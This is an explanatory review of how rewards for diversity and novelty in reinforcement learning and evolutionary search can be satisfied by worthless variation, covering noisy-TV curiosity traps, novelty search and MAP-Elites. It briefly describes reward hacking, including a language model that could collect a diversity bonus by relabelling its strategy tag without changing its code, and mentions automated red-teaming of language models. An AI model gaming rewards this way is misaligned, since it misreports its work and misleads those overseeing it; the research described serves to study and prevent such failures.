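# When Rewards for Diversity Produce Degenerate Behaviour in Machine Learning

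## What diversity pressure is and how worthless variation can satisfy it

Most machine-learning systems improve by raising a score, such as the share of games a chess program wins or the closeness of a translation to a human version. Some designers also reward the system for being different, whether by behaving in new ways, giving varied answers to one question, or disagreeing with other models. *Diversity pressure* is any term in an objective, or any rule of selection, that favours outputs for differing from other or earlier outputs. Random noise and gibberish differ from nearly everything, so a system can often get this reward by producing them. Such *degenerate variation* raises the diversity score but has no value for the designers' purpose.

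Much of the work on the problem uses one of two methods. In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its *policy* so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is its response, and the policy is the model itself. In *evolutionary search*, an algorithm works on a population of candidate solutions. In each generation, it scores them, keeps some, and makes altered copies. Both methods strongly favour whatever raises the number the designer supplies, so both are open to *reward hacking*, obtaining a high reward through a flaw in how the designer measures success, without doing what the designer wanted.

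### Why anyone rewards difference

A search that always favours higher-scoring candidates can get stuck. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with the Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them; you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards. They built mazes that pose the same problem for a simulated robot, with dead ends that come close to the goal but don't reach it. On the harder maze, a search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting robots at random succeeded in 4. Lehman and Stanley instead rewarded a robot for finishing where no earlier robot had finished. They used novelty as a proxy because nobody knows in advance which intermediate behaviours lead to a solution.

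People who test AI systems want diversity for a different reason. *Red teaming* is the search for inputs that make a system misbehave, and a developer who wants to repair a model needs to find many separate faults. Reinforcement learning works against this. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains that once the attacking model has found a few prompts that succeed, training reinforces those few, and nothing in the reward favours looking for others. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes the result as repeated, nearly identical attacks. A model that refuses to help with one crime may still help with another, so testing many versions of one attack reveals little about its other faults.

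Difference also has value when people combine models. An *ensemble* is a group of models whose predictions somebody pools, often by averaging, in the hope that they will not all make the same mistake. For averaged predictions and squared errors, Krogh and Vedelsby proved an exact identity in 1994:

ensemble error = average error of the members − average spread of the members around the ensemble's prediction

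Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The ensemble predicts their mean, 11. Each model's prediction is 3 away from that, so the spread, measured as the average squared distance, is 9. The ensemble's squared error is the average error minus the spread, 10 − 9 = 1. More disagreement would therefore reduce the ensemble's error if the models' individual errors stayed the same, but pulling the models apart usually raises those errors as well. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, derived similar identities for many other ways of scoring errors and concluded that designers should manage a trade-off rather than maximise diversity.

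The usual worry with language models is *mode collapse*, in which a system repeats a few high-scoring outputs and neglects others that are just as good. Ordinary reinforcement learning allows this because it maximises average reward, which a policy can do by giving the same top-scoring answer every time. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models 96 questions with one-word answers, in most cases eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

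How far the collapse extends to longer text is less settled. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat both themselves and one another on open-ended prompts. Its best-known example was a set of metaphors about time that fell into two clusters, rivers and weavers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 new metaphors and found one dominant image, the river, in 80.5% of them, with a long tail of rarer ones. They also criticised the original threshold for similarity, because between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas passed it simply by sharing a topic and a format, as answers to the same prompt do. The original pairs still passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

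### Turning difference into a number

*Novelty* is an output's distance from what the system has produced before, usually from an archive of past behaviours. Lehman and Stanley measure it as the average distance to the *k* nearest earlier examples. If the three nearest earlier robots finished 2, 3 and 4 metres from where a new robot finished, the new robot's novelty is 3. A two-legged walker that falls over in an unfamiliar way also gets a high novelty score, even if it is no closer to walking.

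The *diversity of a set* is how much the outputs in a group differ from one another, and the simplest formula averages the difference over every pair. Six travel suggestions that all name Paris have a diversity of zero, and replacing one with Nairobi raises it. *Disagreement* is the difference between several models' outputs for the same input, as when one model labels a photograph "wolf" and another labels it "husky".

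Each of these needs a rule for measuring how different two things are. In evolutionary search, the rule compares behaviours using a *behaviour descriptor*, a small set of measured features. For the maze robots, the descriptor was only the finishing position, so two robots stuck in the same corner counted as alike however they got there. The choice of features also affects whether searching for different behaviours leads to useful ones. *Quality Diversity* (2016), which set out a common framework for searches that pursue variety and performance together, notes that a robot that keeps reaching new positions in a maze will eventually reach the exit, whereas a search for creatures with different numbers of legs has no particular tendency to find good walkers.

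To compare texts or images, designers mostly use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model computes for each item so that items with similar content get similar lists. They then use the closeness of two lists as a proxy for similarity of meaning. Hong and colleagues combined embeddings with a count of shared word sequences, since two sentences can differ in wording but mean the same thing.

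### Quality plus λ times diversity

The most common way to use such a number is to add it to the ordinary score:

total = quality + λ × diversity

The *diversity weight*, λ, sets how much diversity counts relative to quality. For example, a sound but conventional output with quality 0.9 and diversity 0.1 scores 0.9 + 0.1λ, while a string of gibberish with quality 0.1 and diversity 1.0 scores 0.1 + λ. The gibberish scores higher when 0.9λ > 0.8, which happens once λ exceeds about 0.89.

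If the designer notices the gibberish and subtracts 0.5 from its reward, its total becomes λ − 0.4, and it now wins once λ exceeds about 1.44. If the designer instead gives the diversity reward only to outputs with a quality of at least 0.5, the gibberish scores 0.1 at any λ and never wins.

| λ | Sound output | Gibberish, plain sum | Gibberish, penalty of 0.5 | Gibberish, gate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
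| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 1.10 | 2.10 | 1.60 | 0.10 |

The gate excludes only outputs whose quality falls below it. A mediocre output with quality 0.5 and diversity 1.0 passes, and it scores higher than the sound one once λ exceeds about 0.44.

Some designers multiply the quality and diversity scores instead of adding them. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, does this because one score can overwhelm the other when they are added without careful tuning. Multiplying alone would not fix the example above, where gibberish would still score higher than the sensible output, 0.10 to 0.09. *GARDO* also counts an image's unusualness only if the image is of high quality.

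*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports much the same pattern in a real model. The paper describes a way of training language models to give varied answers and compares it with training on a plain weighted sum. With the weighted sum, variety rose modestly at a diversity weight of 1. At 10 and 100 it rose a great deal, but accuracy on general tests fell when the model was prompted for varied answers. A version trained on diversity alone had the most varied output, and its accuracy under those prompts collapsed. These weights are not comparable with the 0.89 above, because λ depends on the scales of the two scores.

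### Three causes of the failure

In the worked example, the objective favours degenerate variation because λ is too large. Other causes can have the same effect, and lowering λ does not fix all of them.

Sometimes the measure counts differences that do not matter. In a trial run, Parikh used embeddings to measure how widely models' free-form answers were scattered, and Ernie 4.5 was the clearest outlier. Inspection showed that the distance came from wordiness and formatting. When answers were limited to single words, the same model fell in the more conformist half and gave no answer that was unique to it. In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026), a model writes code for optimisation problems, states its strategy in a tag and earns a bonus for variety of strategy. If nobody checked the tag against the code, the model could earn the bonus by changing only the tag. A related fault draws curious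 agents to random noise, which never becomes familiar.

A less obvious weakness of averaging distances over pairs is that repeated answers can score higher than distinct ones. If two of four travel suggestions name one city and two name another, and the cities are at a distance of 1, four of the six pairs differ and the average is 0.67. Four different cities, each 0.6 from the others, average only 0.6. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) saw this happen when they trained a model on average pairwise distance and asked it 100 times to recommend a city. Two cities dominated the replies.

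A second cause is a diversity weight large enough that a model can earn more by being different than by being good. This can happen even when the measure of diversity is sound. It depends on how easy each reward is to earn as well as on its size. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) points out that correct answers to hard reasoning problems are rare during training, so the diversity reward is much easier to get. Hong and colleagues list having to tune the novelty weight as a limitation of their method, since the right value may change with the model or the task.

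The remaining cause is rewarding difference when there is only one right answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses Albert Einstein's birthday as an example. If a model gives six different dates, at least five are wrong, however well the designer measures difference, and any positive λ can only pull the model away from the right answer. A similar problem arises in ensembles when every member could predict the true value but the reward for disagreement pushes them into errors that cancel.

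The causes can also occur together. For example, a model may earn the reward for a correct answer and then add irrelevant text that the measure counts as diversity.

### Five remedies

An *ad hoc penalty* subtracts reward for one observed kind of degenerate variation. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses separate penalties for excessive length, replies in the wrong language and faulty formatting.

A *feasibility constraint* is a condition that an output must meet before it can be rewarded for being different. Evolutionary search uses a *minimal criterion*, a test that a candidate must pass before it can reproduce. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is a *quality gate*, a threshold below which an output receives no diversity reward, as in the worked example.

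A better measure of difference is meant to count only the differences that matter. Chen and colleagues replaced average distance with a determinant, which corresponds to the volume that a set of embeddings spans and shrinks towards zero when answers cluster. Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks that scored well on the usual metrics relied on few tactics, and built a measure of style and tactics instead.

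A *diversity schedule* varies the strength of the pressure according to the goal, the stage of training or the state of the search. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* gradually lowers λ during training and uses a gate to restrict the diversity reward to correct answers.

The last option is to remove the diversity pressure and let variety arise from something else. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats variety as the rational response to uncertainty about what the user wants. Its method trains against a range of possible reward functions instead of one reward plus a diversity bonus. If half the people who ask for a poem want a sonnet and half want a limerick, offering one of each is a good reply even without a diversity bonus.

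## Curious agents drawn to noise, 1991 to 2025

In many tasks an agent earns its first reward only after a long run of correct actions. If a maze gives a point only at the exit, the agent has nothing to learn from until it happens to get there. Designers therefore often add a second reward for exploring. Novelty search compares each behaviour with an archive of earlier ones. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) instead compares what an agent observes with what it had predicted.

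The proposal uses a controller, which chooses actions, and a *world model*, which predicts what the agent will observe next. The controller earns a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. Because the model keeps training on what the agent observes, its errors in familiar places shrink, the reward there falls, and the controller earns more by going elsewhere. Prediction error therefore measures novelty, and the model replaces the archive. The total reward is usually quality plus λ times diversity, where quality is the task's own reward.

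Schmidhuber pointed out the flaw within the year in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). If part of the environment is random, the model keeps making mistakes there, and the controller keeps earning rewards for them even though the model has nothing left to learn.

### Why randomness never stops paying

Take a light that is on or off at random, with equal chances, and write the two states as 1 and 0. If the model predicts some number *p*, its average squared error is

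½(1 − p)² + ½p² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

The best possible prediction for the light is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every observation. Suppose the error in a corridor that always looks the same starts at 1 and halves with each visit. By the fourth visit the corridor gives a reward of 0.125, half as much as the light. The total reward from the corridor can never exceed 2, however many visits the agent makes. The light gives that much in eight observations, and 250 in a thousand.

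The formula separates two kinds of uncertainty. The term (p − 0.5)² is *reducible* (or epistemic) uncertainty, which comes from limited experience and shrinks to zero with more data. The 0.25 is *irreducible* (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which more data cannot remove. A good explorer would look for reducible uncertainty, but the agent observes only the total error, as Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) explain in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*.

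### The noisy television

The standard illustration of a curious agent drawn to noise is a television. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) already described an agent in front of a screen full of white noise, and Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested the idea in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They first trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari video games. In at least 70% of the Atari games, the agents scored more points than random play, although they were not rewarded for points. Noise did not seem to cause trouble in those games, so the researchers built a maze to create the problem.

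Burda and colleagues placed agents in a nine-room maze, starting them in the room furthest from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never got there, but those that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs.

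The problem comes in two forms. In one, the screen is already running, and the agent has to stay and look at it to collect the reward. In the other, as in this maze, the agent produces the randomness itself by using a remote control.

Lowering the curiosity weight helps little here. The task's reward is zero everywhere until the agent reaches the goal, so once the rest of the maze is familiar, the television gives the most reward at any positive weight. A quality gate would not work either, because nothing would pass it before the first success. Penalising the agent for pressing the channel button would fix the problem in this maze, but similar traps occur in games where nobody added a television.

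Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a curious agent drawn to noise in Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game whose first level has 24 rooms. They ran the game with a standard modification that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room cannot predict whether one more step will take it into the next. The agent they rewarded for prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

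Mavor-Parker and colleagues found another in Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes and the banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent trained purely on curiosity kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite as it went. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the game score rose while the car covered much less of the maze, making the score a misleading measure of exploration.

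### Changing what the agent has to predict

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues proposed predicting only what the agent can affect. They trained a network to infer the agent's action from the observations immediately before and after it. The features it learns keep whatever the agent's actions change and tend to drop the rest, such as a screen flickering by itself. The world model then predicts these features instead of the whole image.

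This method fails when the agent has a remote control, because a sudden change of channel is good evidence of which action the agent took, and so the features keep information about the screen. Burda and colleagues used such features in their television maze, and learning still slowed down. The Bank Heist agent used them too. The features can also leave out things that matter but that the agent cannot immediately influence.

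Later in 2018, Burda and colleagues introduced *random network distillation*, which does not involve predicting the future. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network trains to reproduce that list. The agent's reward is the second network's error, which is large for unfamiliar observations and small for familiar ones. The fixed network always gives the same list for the same image, so the second network's target contains no randomness. Both "on" and "off" soon become familiar, so the reward falls towards zero even though the agent still cannot predict when the light will come on.

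In Montezuma's Revenge, this method averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human player. The agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation averaged 400, well below the 2,497 of an agent with no curiosity reward.

A curious agent gets used to a screen that shows only a few pictures, but may not get used to one that rarely repeats itself. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the game image with random photographs, and agents using random network distillation were drawn to them. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) built a maze in which the agent carries a television and sees fresh white noise whenever it watches. Random network distillation did worse there than no curiosity reward. Adding a memory that tries to reconstruct each surprise, and giving large rewards only for surprises it reconstructs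 badly, improved performance by about 25%. The average return was then 0.9, slightly better than the 0.85 with no curiosity reward, but the agent still got its highest curiosity rewards from noise.

Random network distillation also has trouble without a noisy television. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that its reward fades over time because the second network eventually copies the fixed one well enough everywhere. Rare events can also attract the agent even when they are useless. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull once it had collected all the points it could reliably get. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience.

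### Paying only for what the model can learn

Schmidhuber's own remedy in 1991 was to reward *learning progress*, the improvement in the model's predictions, instead of prediction error. The light's error stays at 0.25, so the reward is zero. The corridor's error falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, so the reward is 0.5, then 0.25, and keeps shrinking. In his system, a second module estimated how reliable the world model's predictions were, and the controller's reward was the change in that estimate.

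In a simulated world with 100 states and partly random reactions, the world model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. This comparison is weak because an agent rewarded for raw error might also have beaten random exploration. Improvement is also hard to measure in practice, since it requires knowing, for each observation, how large the model's error would have been before its latest update. In 2018, Burda and colleagues still considered such methods too computationally demanding to scale easily.

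Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained a network to predict both the next observation and how much squared error randomness would cause. The reward is the actual squared error minus this expected noise. For the light, the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In small grid mazes with a television that the agent could switch on, agents rewarded for ordinary prediction error explored far less, while agents given the corrected reward explored almost as well as they did without the television. In Bank Heist, the corrected reward led the car to cover more of the maze but score fewer points.

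The subtraction depends on an accurate estimate of the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues concede that this estimate can be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, which is where an explorer goes. They also set its weight by hand, at 1 in some experiments and 2 in others. With a perfect noise estimate and a weight of 2, the light would give a reward of −0.25, so the agent would have a reason to avoid randomness.

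*Ensemble disagreement*, which Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed for exploration in 2019, needs no estimate of the noise. Several world models train on the same experience, and the agent's reward is the variance of their predictions. The models start out different, so they disagree about places they have seen little of. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the light, the variance is 0.06. With enough data, all three predict 0.5 and the variance is zero, even though each prediction is still wrong every time. The method uses disagreement only to measure missing data and does not train the models to differ.

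Rewarding disagreement between models requires the designer to train several of them, and noise still earns the agent a reward until the models have enough data for their predictions to agree. In the maze where the agent carries its television, Le and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for disagreement also did no better than one with no curiosity reward.

### Learning progress monitoring

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) returned to learning progress, with a way of measuring it that takes less computation. The world model updates at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, trains on a record of recent errors and learns to predict the error that the previous version of the world model would have made in a given situation. The reward is this expected old error minus the current model's actual error, with both on a logarithmic scale, so it measures proportional improvement.

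A simpler design would keep a copy of the old world model and compare its error with the new model's on each new observation, but the result would depend on luck. Suppose the old model predicted 0.4 for the light and the new one predicts 0.5. If the light comes on, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.25, an improvement of 0.11. If it stays off, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and the new model appears worse by 0.09. The error model instead supplies the average old error, 0.26. The new error is 0.25 in both cases, so the improvement is always 0.01 (leaving the logarithms aside).

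Hou and colleagues also proved that the averaged reward is zero when the model has learned nothing and is otherwise at least proportional to the information gained. The proof assumes that the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, so the evidence for more complicated noise is experimental.

In one experiment, the model saw pairs of handwritten digits. The same image always followed a 0, while a random digit from 2 to 9 followed a 1. The reward for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. With noise estimation, this took about 400 steps, and in the meantime the rewards for the two kinds differed, so an agent would have favoured the random pairs for a while.

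The main test of both forms of the noisy-TV problem was a three-room maze with 2,176 states an agent could visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Learning progress monitoring explored the most in both, reaching 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the noisy action. In the third version, which had no noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered observations explored the most, reaching 1,276 states. Learning progress monitoring reached about 1,269, a figure inferred from its average over the three versions.

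Hou and colleagues also adapted Mountain Car, a standard control task, by adding an action that freezes the car and returns random numbers as the observation. They measured what share of the possible combinations of position and speed each agent visited.

| What the curiosity reward measures | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noisy action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
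| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress monitoring's performance fell the least when noise was added. Its lead over ensemble disagreement is less certain, because its result with noise has a margin of 14.6 percentage points and each method had only five runs.

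In three Atari games with a similar noisy action, learning progress monitoring's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored highest in ordinary Space Invaders lost its entire score when the noise was added. Learning progress monitoring held up in both forms of the problem, but there is less evidence for noise from a screen already in the environment, which only the maze tested. The maze, Mountain Car and the Atari games all tested noise that the agent triggers itself.

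### What the better measure costs

Penalising the noisy action would have been simpler in most of these tests, since Hou and colleagues had added the noise and knew which action caused it. Changing the measure means the designer does not have to find every source of noise in advance, but the system needs a second network and a running record of errors. These take about as much computing as noise estimation and less than training an ensemble.

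Learning progress monitoring has a larger drawback when there is no noise to avoid. In the noise-free Mountain Car task, it came fifth of the seven methods that Hou and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that when the model can eventually learn everything, raw prediction error is already a good guide to what is new, and the difference between two error estimates is a weaker signal.

A reward for learning progress also cannot distinguish patterns that are impossible to learn from those that are difficult, because a hard but learnable pattern gives as little reward as static until the model starts to improve on it. Schmidhuber wanted something close to this, a system that would turn to easy tasks before hard ones, but an agent could also abandon a place shortly before its model began to improve there.

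The measure also does not depend on whether what the model learns is useful. An agent earns the same kind of reward for steadily improving its predictions of the patterns on a maze's wallpaper as for learning where the doors lead.

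## Novelty search, viability rules and archives of behaviour, 2008 to 2026

Novelty search rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier candidates, even if a model learns nothing from that behaviour. New but useless behaviour can therefore score as high as useful behaviour.

### Novelty search step by step

Lehman and Stanley introduced the method in 2008. The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor and a way of measuring the distance between two behaviours. The algorithm then repeats a loop:

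1. It runs every candidate in the population and records its behaviour.
2. For each candidate, it finds the *k* most similar behaviours, looking both in the current population and in the archive of past ones.
3. It averages the distances to these neighbours. If d(i, μⱼ) is the distance from candidate *i* to its *j*-th nearest neighbour, the novelty score is ρ(i) = (1/k) × [d(i, μ₁) + … + d(i, μₖ)].
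4. It adds the most novel candidates to the archive.
5. It picks parents, favouring high scores, and makes altered copies of them for the next generation.

The first robot to stop in a corner of a maze may score highly, but its offspring tend to stop nearby. Once the archive holds *k* robots within a metre of the corner, another robot that stops in the corner scores less than 1. Without an archive, the population could move elsewhere, and robots that later stopped in the same corner could score highly again.

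Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search to beat goal-directed search on *deceptive* problems such as their mazes, where following the score leads away from the solution. Goal-directed search keeps rewarding robots for reaching a dead end close to the goal, while novelty search soon stops rewarding them for it. They had two reasons to think that a search without a goal would make progress. First, many different controllers produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than controllers. Second, the number of simple behaviours is limited, so a search that has used them up has to find more complex ones. For example, once robots have hit every nearby wall, their descendants can do something new only by steering around the walls.

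Novelty search solved the harder of two mazes in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when the reward was for closeness to the goal. Novelty search also produced two-legged walkers that travelled significantly further than those from goal-directed search.

Mazes suit novelty search unusually well because the walls limit where a robot can stop, and its success depends on where it stops. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), experience has shown that novelty search gets lost in domains without such limits.

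### The maze with a missing wall

In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, Lehman and Stanley (2010) deliberately opened one wall of a maze so that a robot that got out could keep earning novelty by stopping at one new spot after another in the empty space beyond. Each spot was new by the chosen measure, but none of them helped the search reach the goal.

One maze experiment compared three methods for evolving robots. The first rewarded closeness to the goal, and the second rewarded novelty alone. The third, *minimal criteria novelty search*, also rewarded novelty, but a robot could reproduce only if it ended its trial inside the maze. This method found solutions more consistently than the other two.

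The criterion doesn't depend on how close a robot gets to the goal. A robot in a dead end next to the goal passes, and so does one in the furthest corner, so the rule doesn't bring back the deception that novelty search was meant to avoid. The designer also doesn't have to set a weight, as they would for a penalty on leaving the maze. That penalty would have to outweigh the extra novelty available outside, and the designer would have to guess how much that was.

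In a second experiment, the robot had to reach two points, and minimal criteria novelty search was again the most consistent method. Lehman and Stanley justified the approach by comparing it with nature, arguing that every successful organism has to survive and reproduce, and that evolution can be seen as finding many different ways to do so.

They also described two limits. If the criterion is too strict, most candidates fail it, and the search wastes trials on them. If no candidate passes, all of them score zero and the algorithm chooses parents at random. With a hard criterion, the first generation therefore needs a *seed*, a candidate that already passes. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a later variant that starts with a threshold every candidate passes and raises it during the run.

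### Why a penalty does not fit a novelty score

In ordinary evolutionary optimisation, designers usually deal with candidates that break the rules by lowering their scores. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius explain in *Constrained Novelty Search* why this is awkward for novelty. Unlike a quality score, a novelty score depends on how a candidate compares with others. Suppose an unplayable game map looks much like a playable one. Lowering the unplayable map's score doesn't stop it from making the playable map look less novel. The designer could instead adjust the distance between the two maps, but it isn't clear by how much.

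Liapis and colleagues worked with maps for strategy games, which need to be varied but also playable. Each map was a grid of passable and impassable tiles, with resources and players' bases. To count as playable, or *feasible*, a map needed open paths from every base to every other base and every resource. The distance between two maps was the share of tiles on which they differed. About 30,000 in a million random maps were playable on the smallest grid, which was 8 by 8 tiles, but only 10 in a million were playable on the largest, which was 16 by 16.

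A minimal criterion works badly on the large grid. A first generation of 100 random maps has about one chance in a thousand of containing a playable one, and until one appears the search has no guidance. Even then, the criterion discards every unplayable offspring, including maps that are one tile away from being playable.

Their solution keeps two populations. The algorithm selects playable maps for novelty, measured only against other playable maps, and selects unplayable maps for being less broken. A playable map has a brokenness score of zero. A map with two connected bases and four resources has eight routes from a base to a resource, so walling off one resource blocks two of them and gives a score of 2/8, or 0.25. Offspring are placed in the population that matches their own playability, even if their parent is in the other one. Playable maps produce at least half of all offspring,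 so that a newly found one has a chance to multiply.

Liapis and colleagues called this *feasible-infeasible novelty search*. They also tried a *dual* version, in which unplayable maps are selected for novelty too. They ran each method 50 times for 100 generations with offspring that mostly combined two parent maps, then did the same with offspring that altered a single parent. The table shows the results on the large grid. Diversity is the average share of tiles that differed between two playable maps at the end of a run.

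| Method | Runs that found a playable map, combining parents | Diversity | Runs that found a playable map, altering one parent | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 34 | 0.00 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Minimal criterion | 7 | 0.18 | 50 | 0.54 |
| Feasible-infeasible | 50 | 0.36 | 50 | 0.54 |
| Dual | 30 | 0.29 | 50 | 0.52 |

Plain novelty search often found a playable map and then lost it in the next generation, because its score did not reward playability. Its diversity was zero because it ended with almost no playable maps.

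The two-population method had a large advantage when offspring combined two parents. When offspring altered a single parent, the minimal criterion also succeeded in every run and reached the same final diversity, but it took about 20 generations to find its first playable map, while the two-population method took about 6. Starting the search with one hand-made playable map helped the minimal criterion. With combined parents, its diversity on the large grid rose to 0.27, still below the 0.36 and 0.43 of the two-population methods.

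The high diversity from altering one parent may be partly degenerate. The distance measure counts tiles, so scattering random changes over a map raises its novelty even if a player would not find the map any different. Liapis and colleagues acknowledge that the high diversity could be an artefact of this measure.

### MAP-Elites

A pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish an excellent candidate from one that barely passes. *Quality-diversity search* tries to produce a collection whose members differ from one another and are each as good as possible of their kind. An early version from 2011, *novelty search with local competition*, rewards a candidate for its novelty and also for the share of its nearest neighbours that it outperforms. The most widely used version is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015:

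1. Divide the range of each feature in the behaviour descriptor into intervals, which together form a grid of cells.
2. Generate some random candidates, run them, and put each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, with equal chances, and make an altered copy of the candidate in it.
4. Run the copy to measure its quality, or *fitness*, and its behaviour.
5. If the matching cell is empty, store the copy there. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever candidate has the higher fitness. Return to step 3.

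The archive is both the population and the final result. One use is collecting different ways for a robot to walk. A gait that hardly uses one leg may be slow, but it only has to beat other gaits of that type to be kept, and it becomes valuable if that leg breaks.

MAP-Elites has no diversity weight λ, because candidates compete only on quality and only within a cell. The gibberish in the earlier example therefore could not replace a sensible output in the same cell. However, the algorithm stores any candidate that falls in an empty cell, so gibberish can enter the archive that way and stay until a better output replaces it.

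The usual score for a whole archive, the *QD-score*, is the sum of the fitness values in all the occupied cells. A high score can therefore hide the low fitness of individual candidates. An archive with ten candidates of fitness 90 scores 900, while one with a hundred candidates of fitness 10 scores 1,000.

Researchers now also use these archives for text. *DéjàQ* (2026) evolves a varied set of training questions that are hard for a language model but still solvable, and other projects build archives of test prompts for red teaming. Some versions add a feasibility test to the archive. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) checks whether each candidate completes the task and chooses successful candidates first as parents. According to the paper, the main difficulty is finding a success test, a fitness measure and a descriptor that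 work well together.

### Descriptors unrelated to the task

With an unsuitable descriptor, the search can fill its grid without getting better at the task. *Quality Diversity* tested this by sending simulated robots through three mazes with several routes to the goal. One descriptor was the robot's finishing position. The other recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, south, east or west in each fifth of its trial. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible behaviours, and robots could in principle display all of them without reaching the goal.

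The researchers wanted robots that varied in the direction they faced, so the obvious method was to search with the facing descriptor. On the easiest maze this usually worked. Reaching the goal was worth 1,000 points, so a perfect archive would score 1,024,000, and most runs of MAP-Elites scored more than 950,000. Three of the 20 runs scored only about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, the last an average of about 411 points per cell. Their archives had the greatest possible variety, with every cell full, but many of the cells held robots that had only driven around inside the maze's main dead end, facing in different directions.

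On the two harder mazes, every method that searched only with the facing descriptor made significantly less progress than a search for closeness to the goal. Only one of these methods reached the goal on the hardest maze, with two solutions in 20 runs. Searching by finishing position did much better. On the hardest maze, it produced a better collection of facing patterns than searching for those patterns directly, because it got robots out of dead ends.

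The remedy was to use both descriptors at once. The most consistent method rewarded a robot for finishing somewhere new, for facing in a new pattern, and for doing better than robots with similar facing patterns. It was among the best in all three mazes at producing good robots with varied facing patterns, but finishing position alone was better for simply getting through the hardest maze. *Quality Diversity* also suggests that designers test a proposed descriptor beforehand by checking whether novelty search with it beats a search for the goal. If it doesn't, the descriptor probably won't lead the search past dead ends.

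Putting every feature that might matter into one descriptor multiplies the number of cells. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and ten give 10 billion. Designers can fix the number of cells, but then each cell covers a wide range of behaviour. In *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a leading successor to MAP-Elites, using a benchmark built to make most candidates behave alike. With ten features and 10,000 cells, the search eventually placed each batch of 540 candidates in only about 30 cells, so it could no longer distinguish the candidates that were moving towards unexplored behaviour.

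Tjanaka and colleagues replaced the cell-by-cell record that guides the search with a neural network, which can give different values to two candidates in the same cell. Their method outperformed the older one on the benchmarks. It also lets a designer use examples to specify the variety they want. Given a set of landscape photographs, for instance, the search finds hikers dressed to suit them. The designer doesn't have to invent features but still has to choose relevant pictures.

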